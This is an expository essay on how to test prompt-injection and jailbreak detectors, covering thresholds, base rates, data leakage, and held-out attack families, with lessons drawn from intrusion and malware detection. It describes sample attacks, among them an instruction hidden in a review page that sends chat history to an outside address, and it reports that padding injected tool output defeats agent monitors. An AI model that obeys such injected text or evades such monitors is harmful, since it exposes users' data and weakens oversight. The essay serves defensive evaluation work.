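# How well red-teaming datasets represent real attackers, and testing detectors by attack family

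## What attack detectors are and how they are tested

Large language models take in text and produce text. Companies build them into chatbots, document tools and agents, which are programs that carry out a task by calling other software. Some people write text meant to make these systems break their rules or act against their users. A common defence is a detector, which labels each input as an attack or as benign before the main model acts on it. The detector can be a classifier or a second language model used as a judge. Developers train and score detectors on red-teaming datasets, which are collections of attacks that researchers, contest players or programs produced for testing. It is an open question how well a high score on such a dataset predicts a detector's performance against real attackers.

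### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses when a user asks for the ending directly, so the user asks for a short play in which a librarian tells a colleague how the book ends. If the play reveals the ending, the jailbreak has worked.

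A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an application that tells a model to summarise the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, where a sentence added at the end tells the model to print "Injected". A model that obeys the added sentence prints that word instead of a summary. The injection is direct if the user typed the sentence to get round the operator's instructions, and indirect if it arrived in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, in which case the user is the victim.

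The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The difference matters for datasets because a detector that looks for harmful requests would miss an injected instruction to print the word "Injected", which breaks no safety rule. Some attacks belong to both classes, such as jailbreak phrasing hidden in a document that an agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that injection is hard to rule out by design because current models enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions and the untrusted text beside them. A detector can only estimate from the text which parts are the developer's instructions and which are untrusted.

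### Where the detector sits

In a chatbot, the detector reads the user's message and either forwards it to the model or blocks it. According to Jacob and colleagues, the company behind an application can run the detector on its own requests, or the model's provider can run it on everything that arrives, including ordinary chat, where people have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversation. The provider's job is harder because a vast amount of its traffic is harmless, and regularly flagging chat would make the model irritating to use.

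A detector has more text to scan when it protects an agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrails that Meta runs in production and gives the example of a travel-planning agent. The agent opens a review page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. Meta's detector, PromptGuard 2, scans the page first, and if it flags the page, the text never enters the agent's context (the material the model works from). If the detector misses the instruction, a separate monitor compares the agent's actions with the user's request and can still stop the agent before it sends any data.

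False alarms can also disrupt legitimate tasks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed simulated agent tasks, including one in which a user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned a one-line confirmation, and PIGuard, a publicly released detector, gave that line an attack score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that drops flagged outputs would have failed this user even though no attacker was involved. An agent usually reads several outputs per task, so errors accumulate. ProtectAI v2, another released detector, flagged 30.1% of the benign outputs in one set of simulated tasks, including at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks.

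### From collected attacks to a trained detector

PromptShield's development followed the usual cycle, which begins with making attacks. Jacob and colleagues took ordinary requests from public datasets and added injections using four templates: the attacker's task alone, the task after a request to disregard earlier instructions, the task after a fake finished answer, and a combination of the last two. They also included attacks from another injection framework and entries from HackAPrompt, a public prompt-hacking contest. They left out attacks found by numerical optimisation because those take a lot of computation to produce. For PromptGuard 2, Meta's developers used a similar mixture of curated attack collections, synthetic attacks, and results from red-teaming earlier versions of the detector.

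Developers next collect benign text, which Jacob and colleagues drew from chat logs and instruction datasets. At this step developers also decide what counts as an attack, and their definitions differ. PromptShield labels a harmful request as benign if it contains no injection. Meta's jailbreak test set for PromptGuard 2 labels prompts by technique alone, whether or not the content is harmful. By contrast, *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign. Under that rule, every specialised jailbreak detector in the comparison wrongly flagged more than 25% of such prompts on average. Part of that figure reflects a disagreement over labels, since a detector built to spot the wrapper is meant to flag these prompts, but users with harmless requests are still blocked.

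Developers then divide the samples into a training set, a smaller validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Jacob and colleagues used different source datasets for training and testing. They also linked the original task to the injected one with ten phrases in training and eleven different phrases in the test, so that a detector could not pass by memorising the wording. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, kept every paraphrase or disguised copy of a sample in the same set as its original.

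Training a detector is routine. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models of various sizes on 20,000 samples, about half of them attacks. That balance helps the model learn, but it doesn't reflect how often attacks occur in real use.

### Thresholds and scores

A trained detector scores each input and flags those that reach a threshold, which someone has to choose. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so catching more attacks may mean blocking more legitimate users.

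Released detectors often come with a default threshold of 0.5. Shire and Kim chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on the validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. One model's chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in random seed, while its F1 on the test data barely changed. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data, but wrote that they should have used the validation data because whoever maintains a deployed detector will not necessarily have test data to tune on. Liu also set thresholds on the test data and noted that this favours the detectors.

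AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It also equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Its main weakness is that it gives little weight to false-positive rates below 1%, which may be the only rates at which anyone would run the detector. That range makes up one hundredth of the plot's area, so a detector that catches no attacks there loses only 0.01 of AUC.

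By Meta's own figures, the first PromptGuard had a slightly higher AUC on an English jailbreak set (0.987) than the larger version of PromptGuard 2 (0.98). But with the threshold set so that 1% of benign prompts raise an alarm, the older model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the newer one caught 97.5%. Researchers who care about deployment now usually use this second measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it decides which to allow or block.

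The last step of the cycle is a comparison on a public benchmark. Results from different test sets are not comparable, even at the same false-positive rate. According to Jacob and colleagues, Meta had reported that the first PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% on PromptShield's test data at about the same rate, and Meta later reported 21.2%. These figures could all be correct, because the test sets differ and Jacob and colleagues counted only the model's label for injections, ignoring its label for jailbreaks.

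Nearly all such figures come from static attacks, which the tester fixes before the detector sees them. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector, so Liu calls his own detection rates upper bounds. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) suggest that a small change may be enough to evade detection. They studied a related kind of detector, which reads the record of an agent's tool calls after the session has ended. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the tool output that carried the injection reduced recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for one detector and from 68.2% to zero for another. They did not check whether the padded injections would still fool an agent. They also audited eleven evaluations by other researchers and found that only one included adaptive attackers.

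### When attacks are rare

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign inputs, which makes 999 false alarms. Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are right, or about 8%. If the developer can cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall, the false alarms drop to about 100 and roughly 47% of alarms are right. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of attacks among all inputs, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

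$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same numbers for defences against deepfakes, and adds a case in which attacks are ten times as common and the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Precision is then about 48%, the same as if the false-positive rate had been cut tenfold instead. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC do not depend on the share of attacks, so the problem can be completely invisible in test results. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the base-rate argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection.

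Measured precision falls as attacks become rarer, as the formula predicts. Shire and Kim's best model had a precision of 0.893 with nine benign inputs per attack and 0.070 with 999. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test samples. One of their own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacked. Its precision at that rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on which benign sessions they counted, so the choice of benign text matters about as much as the rarity of attacks.

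The attack shares in these calculations are assumptions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that operators rarely know the true share, and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. The precision a detector needs depends on what an alarm triggers. A request for confirmation before a large bank transfer is a small inconvenience compared with the loss it might prevent, so an operator can tolerate many false alarms. Fewer are tolerable if each one cancels a routine task.

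### Fidelity, leakage and usefulness

Three questions about a benchmark score are easy to confuse, but a dataset can do well on one and badly on another. The first is how closely the dataset matches observed attacks in technique, goal, form, channel and frequency, which is called fidelity. Observed attacks are those recorded where someone used them for their own ends. The second is whether there is leakage, which is information shared between training and test data that raises the test score but will be absent in use. The third is whether the detector with the better score is the better one to run.

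A dataset can have high fidelity, because every sample is an observed attack, and still have leakage between training and test. In a hypothetical example, a company logs 1,000 real attacks on its own chatbot, and 600 of them are near-copies of one prompt that spread on a forum. If the company splits the samples at random, copies land in both sets, and much of the detector's recall comes from recognising text it saw in training. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a new prompt.

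Leakage can occur even when the training data contains no copies of the test attacks. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the attacks in the test half of BIPIA, a benchmark of injections planted in emails, tables and code answers, and found none. But the training data contained 1,116 other BIPIA inputs, made by the same process and planted in the same kinds of document. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA's test half and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

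AgentDojo has the opposite problem. It is independent of the detector's training data, but it is doubtful that its attacks represent real ones well. A detector called Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections at the same false-positive rate, and Liu found none of the benchmark's attack templates in the injection datasets used to train it, though a search for exact text can miss paraphrases. But the benchmark's attacks are very uniform, and attackers elsewhere have no reason to keep to the same wording. In the recorded AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues examined, at least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no benign run, so a rule that searched for those strings reached an AUC of 0.998.

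Even with a careful split, a high test score doesn't show that a detector is usable. Shire and Kim kept related samples together when they split their data, and their best model still reached an F1 of 0.988 on the test set. They then tested it on 872 benign prompts from public collections, chosen because they touched on security, system prompts or instructions, and it blocked 31% of them. Because the prompts were chosen this way, that rate is closer to what a company would see if its customers were programmers asking about security, and it is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

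## What different ways of splitting the data measure

Developers who split the same pool of attacks in different ways can get very different scores for the same kind of detector. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) reviewed the methods statisticians use when samples are related. They found that these methods share the principle that test data should reflect the new observations the model will meet. Developers don't know what attackers will send next month, so every split relies on a guess.

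### What each split estimates

Suppose a dataset holds four attack families: role-play, instructions hidden in documents, requests in disguised spelling, and fake messages from the operator. A random split puts samples of all four in both the training and test sets. The resulting score estimates recall on new samples of those families, and it predicts recall in use if attackers keep sending the same families in about the same proportions. In their review of how ecologists test models, *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) similarly say that a random split may be a fair test if a model will only make predictions about the same animals or places that supplied its training data.

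A detector's recall can change with the proportions of attack families, even if no new family appears. If a detector catches every role-play attack and 90% of hidden instructions, its recall is 0.99 on a test set with nine role-play attacks for every hidden instruction. If attackers reverse the proportions, recall falls to 0.91. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world changes between training and test data, calls this subpopulation shift and usually reports the worst result over the groups. Its model for spotting toxic comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on the group of comments where it did worst.

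In leave-one-family-out testing, the developer trains on three of the four families, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each family has been the test set once. The recall is then an estimate for families the detector has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states the assumption behind this kind of test, which is that training and test domains come from one "meta-distribution" over domains, where a domain is a set of examples collected under the same conditions. For attacks, this means that the process that produced the known families will also produce the next ones. If so, the average of the held-out recalls estimates the expected recall on the next family.

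Leave-one-dataset-out works the same way but holds out a whole dataset. The held-out dataset may contain only familiar attack families, but it differs from the training data in its authors, formatting, labelling rules and the channel the attacks came through. The score predicts recall in use if a company's traffic differs from the training datasets about as much as they differ from each other. Good evidence for this approach comes from medicine. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, 2024) trained models to diagnose heart conditions using 103,438 recordings from five sources. Random splits consistently overestimated performance on a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Holding out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias, though they varied more.

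A developer can also train on attacks from before a certain date and test on later ones. The later attacks include new samples of old families and new families, in the proportions in which they arrived, so this split measures overall recall directly. It predicts future recall if the next period differs from the past about as much as the test period did. Roberts and colleagues advise making the test period about as long as the period the model has to predict, so a developer who retrains every three months should test on three months of attacks. The dates must be those on which attackers used the attacks, and a dataset's publication date is a poor substitute. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) checked models of where species live against later observations and found that random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16. Splitting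 the map into blocks about as wide as the distance over which neighbouring observations resemble each other removed most of the bias.

Testing each kind of change alone can miss failures that appear when several changes coincide. In one of Koh and colleagues' datasets, a model that classified land use from satellite images differed in accuracy between world regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images. A detector might likewise catch a new attack family in a familiar format, and familiar attacks in a new format, but miss a new family in a type of tool output it has never processed.

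### Three routes of leakage

Random splits are also prone to leakage, and the simplest cause is near-duplicates, like the copies of one forum prompt in the hypothetical company's log. Suppose a dataset holds five copies of a prompt and the developer randomly sends 80% of all samples to training. For any copy that lands in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other four is in training is $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%. Developers can prevent this by removing near-duplicates or by keeping all the copies on one side of the split, as Shire and Kim did.

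The same prompt can also appear in more than one dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared 18 public datasets of attacks and benign prompts and found that 10.5% of entries were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. If a developer holds out one of the affected datasets without removing duplicates, copies of some of its prompts remain in the training data.

The second route is through siblings, which are samples made from one template or by one generator. They are harder to find because most of their words can differ. A developer might write a role-play template with slots for a character and a request, then fill it with 50 characters and 20 requests to make 1,000 prompts. A search for near-duplicates could miss most of them, yet a detector could catch them all by learning only the fixed wording around the slots. Language models that generate attacks can also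 repeat certain phrases. The BIPIA inputs that Liu found in PIGuard's training data are an example of this route. To close this route, developers have to record which template, seed prompt or generator produced each sample and split the data by that record.

The third route is source identity. Suppose all the attacks in a collection come from a forum and all the benign text comes from a company's email archive, so only the benign samples begin with a subject line. A detector that treats subject lines as a sign of safety will get a perfect score on a random split, but it will let through an injection that arrives by email. Removing duplicates and grouping samples by template would not fix this, because the shortcut comes from how the developer assembled the collection.

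Many public collections have this problem. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main tests (two of the original 18 were merged), six contain only attacks and five contain only benign text. Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, using features extracted from a language model's internal activity. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A detector could therefore use the source as a shortcut, though this result doesn't prove that detectors do. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the detector's average AUC barely changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

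Leave-one-dataset-out testing helps because a detector can't have learned the label of a source it has never seen, although it may still confuse the new source with a similar one. AUC compares attacks with benign inputs, so it can't be computed for a dataset with only one label. The developer can report recall or the false-positive rate for that dataset, or pool the scores from several held-out datasets before computing AUC, as Fomin did.

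### From held-out recall to expected recall

Koh and colleagues describe training and test data as mixtures of the same domains with different weights. The same idea gives a formula for combining recall on known and new families. If $v$ is the share of incoming attacks that come from new families, then

$$\text{expected recall}=(1-v)\,R_{\text{known}}+v\,R_{\text{new}}.$$

The formula is a weighted average, so any error comes from its inputs. A developer can estimate $R_{\text{known}}$ with a random split that keeps copies and siblings together, and $R_{\text{new}}$ with the mean of the leave-one-family-out results.

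In an invented example, a detector has a recall of 0.99 on known families, measured with a random split. When the developer holds out each of the four families in turn, recall on the held-out family is 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.65. If 20% of incoming attacks come from new families, expected recall is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.65$, or 0.92. If 60% do, it is 0.79. The detector would therefore be expected to miss about 8% of attacks in the first case and 21% in the second, compared with 1% on the random split.

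A developer can't estimate $v$ from a dataset made for testing. That takes a record of observed attacks sorted into families, and a developer without one can only report expected recall over a range of values of $v$. The estimate of $R_{\text{new}}$ may also be too low, because each held-out run trains on three families and the finished detector will train on all four. Roberts and colleagues say it is safe to assume that a final model trained on all the data will do better than its held-out scores. With only four families, each run loses a large part of the variety in the training data, so the difference might be substantial.

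### How precise four families can be

The four recalls in the invented case have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the standard error of their mean is about $0.30/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.15. If each family contained 1,000 prompts and the developer wrongly treated all 4,000 as independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/4000}$, or about 0.0075, twenty times too small. Collecting more prompts from the same families would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between families. To bring it down to 0.05 with the same spread, the developer would need about 37 families.

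Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss of information, due to Leslie Kish. As *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives it, the design effect is

$$1+\rho(\bar n-1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of samples in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between samples in the same group. The variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent samples by this factor. In the invented case $\rho$ is about 0.37, so the variance is about 370 times larger, and the 4,000 prompts are worth about as much as 11 independent ones for estimating recall on the next family.

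*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for such correlations. If all the results within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation for confidence intervals when an evaluation is small, including when its questions come in groups. Four families are far too few for either method. In the invented case, even the standard 95% interval for a mean of four values, which uses the wider *t* distribution, runs from 0.17 to 1.13, although recall can't exceed 1.

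The held-out results aren't independent of each other either, since any two of the four runs share two of their three training families. Hornung and colleagues note that such overlap makes the variance of cross-validation estimates very hard to work out. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) cites a proof by Nadeau and Bengio that, for repeated random splits, no general unbiased estimator of that variance can be built from linear or quadratic combinations of the test errors. So the figure of 0.15 is itself rough. A developer with four families should publish all four recalls, because a mean of 0.65 doesn't show that the detector nearly always catches one family and usually misses another.

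### Benign text and the threshold

Holding out attack families but splitting the benign text at random tests how a detector handles new kinds of attack, but not how it handles benign text from new sources. A detector could learn to recognise the benign sources in its training data and flag everything else. It would catch the held-out attacks because they are unfamiliar, and pass the benign test samples because they come from familiar sources. Recall and the false-positive rate would both look excellent, but in use the detector would flag ordinary text from any new source.

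Each test should therefore hold out a benign source along with the attack family. False-positive rates can differ a lot between held-out sources. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in Fomin's main test wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in one held-out collection of instructions, but 17.4% of emails from the Enron archive. The rate for Enron emails was about 1% when other Enron emails were in the training data. A company that trains a detector on its own benign traffic and expects that traffic to stay the same has less need to hold out benign sources.

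The threshold has to come from data outside the held-out fold, as with an ordinary test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call tuning on the test domain "oracle" selection and don't accept it as a valid benchmarking method. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains from new training methods on one image benchmark vanished when researchers stopped tuning on the test domain. For detectors, Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because a held-out family could have a high AUC even if all its attacks score below the threshold the developer would have chosen.

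Testers can set the threshold on validation samples from the training families and benign sources. This assumes that new inputs will get similar scores, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on known sources may give a much higher rate on a new one. Testers should report the false-positive rate measured on the held-out source. They can also hold out two pairs, each with an attack family and a benign source, and use one pair to choose the threshold and the other for the test.

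Researchers disagree about whether to choose settings on validation data from the training domains or from separate, unfamiliar ones. Koh and colleagues got comparable or better results with separate domains, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that data from the training domains worked better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own datasets usually had many more domains. A developer with four attack families who reserves one for the threshold and one for the test has only two left for training, so setting the threshold on validation data from the training families is probably more practical.

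### Broad and narrow families

Held-out recall also depends on how broadly the developer defines a family. If each template counts as its own family, other templates with the same mechanism stay in training, and held-out recall will be close to recall on a random split. If all indirect injections count as one family, the detector is tested on them after training on no examples of an instruction hidden in a document. That test is much harder, and may be harder than anything the detector will encounter in use.

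Ecologists have the same problem when they choose how large an area to hold out. Roberts and colleagues simulated species on a grid where a model's errors were correlated up to about ten cells apart. Random splits made the models look too accurate, and the held-out blocks had to be substantially larger than ten cells to give a good estimate of accuracy. But very large blocks can remove entire climates from the training data, so the model is tested on conditions it wasn't trained on. In a study of Douglas fir, the correlation between errors had almost vanished by 220 kilometres, but accuracy kept falling at much greater distances. Roberts and colleagues thought that the relationships between the trees and their environment probably changed from one region to another.

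Attack families may not have a single correct size either. Roberts and colleagues advise ecologists predicting for a new group of species to hold out groups from the same level of the evolutionary tree. Similarly, a developer should hold out templates when expecting new templates for old mechanisms, and whole mechanisms when expecting new ones. The choice can greatly change measured accuracy. In Fomin's collection, accuracy on two datasets of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time to 44.6% when both were absent from training.

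The three inputs to the recall formula need to use the same definition of a family. Suppose 60% of incoming attacks use new templates but only 5% use new mechanisms. Combining $v=0.6$ with a recall measured on held-out mechanisms would wrongly count most of the new templates as new mechanisms and make expected recall too low. Developers can also hold out progressively broader families and note where recall falls below an acceptable level. Roberts and colleagues describe the same procedure for ecological models and call the limit a "forecast horizon".

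### Will future families resemble past ones?

The main objection to leave-one-family-out is that future families may differ systematically from past ones. Once a detector blocks the known families, attackers have a reason to look for attacks it misses, and they will keep using the ones they find. Datasets also cover past attacks selectively, because researchers include what they can find or have the resources to generate. The hospitals that supplied Leinonen and colleagues with heart recordings weren't trying to defeat a classifier, so the low bias in that study may not carry over to attacks. If every new attack in the invented case came from a family as hard to detect as the hardest of the four, expected recall at $v=0.6$ would be 0.55 instead of 0.79.

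The estimate can also be too low, because many new families may be combinations of old techniques, which a detector could recognise better than the held-out families. Fomin raises a similar concern about holding out datasets. If the datasets were made by similar methods, the test understates the drop in performance after deployment, and if they don't represent real traffic, the error could go in either direction. The test also doesn't measure how well a detector would cope with an adaptive attacker.

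These are strong reasons not to treat 0.65 as a forecast, but the recall of 0.25 doesn't depend on any assumption about the future. When the training data contained no examples of one family, the detector missed three quarters of that family's attacks. The random split, with a recall of 0.99, did not reveal this weakness. The detector can therefore fail badly on an unfamiliar family, which gives the developer a reason to add a second defence. High recall on all four families would be weaker evidence that the detector can handle unfamiliar attacks, because an attacker needs only one family that it misses.

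A low score still needs a check, since the family might be hard to detect even with examples in training. Koh and colleagues checked this on several of their datasets by adding data from the test domains to the training set and retesting. They also found that a model's performance on records of police stops in New York differed greatly between racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups and locations with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so a mismatch between training and test data was not the cause. For the family with a recall of 0.25, the developer could train on half the templates and test on the other half. If recall rises to 0.95, the detector was missing those attacks because they were unfamiliar, and collecting examples sooner would help. If it stays near 0.25, more examples of the same kind probably won't be enough.

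## Earlier evidence from malware and intrusion detection

Developers of intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of a break-in, needed realistic test attacks long before chatbot developers did. In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a large comparison of these systems, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some of the test attacks were of types absent from the training data, so the comparison included an early version of the held-out family test.

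### The DARPA evaluation

Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, used artificial attacks and artificial normal traffic because recording a real network would have exposed private information, and attacking one could have damaged it. Removing that information from a recording would have meant checking every email and file transfer. They simulated a small Air Force base, where programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks, followed by two weeks of unlabelled test traffic. The data contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types.

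At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each of the four attack categories detected, on average, 63% to 93% of attacks whose types had appeared in training. For new types, the rate fell below 25% for denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine, and for remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. It did not change significantly for probes, which scan a network for weak points, or for user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. These comparisons rest on small numbers, because the test data held only 120 attacks, 17 of them probes.

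Lippmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the new attacks resembled the old ones. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses, but many of them still opened an administrator's command line, which looked much the same in the recorded traffic. Small changes could also hide a known attack. Most systems missed a variant that differed from the training version only in the size of the files it downloaded.

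A new family is therefore easier to detect if it leaves familiar traces, whatever the attacker's aim. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) criticised the evaluation's four categories because they group attacks by aim rather than by the traces they leave. From a detector's position, the attacks in the denial-of-service category have almost nothing in common. Holding out one such category might remove several unrelated families at once, or leave close relatives of the held-out attacks in the training data.

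### Was the traffic realistic?

McHugh's main objection concerned false alarms. The evaluators said their normal traffic resembled that of real Air Force bases, but published no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms at a similar rate on both. Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, which can look like attacks, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included them. The simulated base averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that he checked, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. The evaluators reported false alarms per day, a figure that might be ten to a hundred times higher for the same detector on a busier network.

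The mix of attacks also differed from what people reported at the time. The data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most commonly reported attack. An overall detection rate on that mix was unlikely to match performance in the field. Attacks other than probes targeted only a few machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

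He also questioned which unit the percentages were based on. One system might make a decision about every packet and another about every session, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean something different for each. The same problem arises when a prompt-injection detector scans a long web page in segments. If it wrongly flags 1% of benign segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in about 18% of benign 20-segment pages.

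McHugh worked mainly from published documents, and he allowed that the artificial setting might not have affected the results, but he argued that the evaluators had to show this and had not. Mahoney and Chan later found direct evidence of a shortcut. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) describes their finding. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many times routers can forward it. Counter values of 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could have found some attacks from that number alone, much as a search for five fixed strings finds the successful attacks in AgentDojo.

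The evaluators continued to describe both the traffic and the attacks as realistic, including in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, a later paper by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann. McHugh gave little weight to the false-alarm results, but he accepted that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, because this result hardly depended on the background traffic. He thought researchers could have reached that finding with much less effort. A dataset can be good enough to show that a detector misses unfamiliar attacks, even if the dataset's benign text is too artificial to give a useful false-positive rate.

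### Duplicates in KDD Cup 99

Many later researchers used the DARPA traffic in the form of KDD Cup 99, a dataset that describes each network connection by 41 features. Tavallaee and colleagues found that only 1.07 million of its 4.9 million training records were distinct. Redundant copies made up 93% of the attack records and 16% of the normal ones. Many papers drew both their training and test samples from this training set, so copies of the same record could appear in both and inflate the scores.

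To see how hard the task was, Tavallaee and colleagues trained 21 classifiers, using seven standard methods on each of three random samples of 50,000 records. All 21 correctly labeled the same 98% of the full training set and the same 87% of the official test set. That left little room for a better method to stand out. Duplicate records only partly explain this, since all 21 classifiers were right on 94% of the distinct training records.

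Duplicate records can also lower a score. A support vector machine was only 65% accurate on the original test set, largely because it misclassified one very common record. Its accuracy rose on a revised test set that contained that record only once.

The revised dataset, NSL-KDD, has no exact duplicates and gives extra weight to records that some of the 21 classifiers got wrong. This makes it better for comparing methods, but because its developers chose the mix by difficulty, accuracy on it does not estimate accuracy on any real network. Filtering a jailbreak benchmark to keep only the hard prompts has the same benefit and drawback.

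Researchers mostly used KDD Cup 99 to test anomaly detection, in which a system learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) calls anomaly detection a popular strategy in intrusion detection research. Tavallaee and colleagues noted that many papers reported 98% detection with 1% false alarms, yet few commercial products used anomaly detection and practitioners considered it immature. Tavallaee and colleagues attributed this contrast to flaws in the dataset.

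McHugh's version of the base-rate argument is another explanation. If a system makes a million decisions a day and its operator can check only 100 alerts a day, its false-positive rate has to be below about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in those papers.

### Time order and the share of malware

Malware researchers could measure the effect of a bad split more directly, because they had dated samples. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In one setting they split the apps at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. In the other they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware, and the table gives their F1 scores for the cases where that share was the same in the training and test data.

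| Split | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By time | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| By time | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, which is close to estimates for real Android apps, the classifiers' scores fell sharply when the test apps were newer than the training apps. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute this to malware changing over time while staying similar within families, since a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training set. The comparison may overstate the effect of leakage, because the time-ordered classifiers also had less training data and went up to two years without retraining. Even with retraining, classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time, according to the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024).

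With 90% malware, the drop almost disappears, because a classifier can get a high F1 by flagging everything when most samples are malicious. A program that labeled every app as malware would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95, which is about what both classifiers achieved in the time-ordered test. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. On a prompt benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.7 is only slightly better than that.

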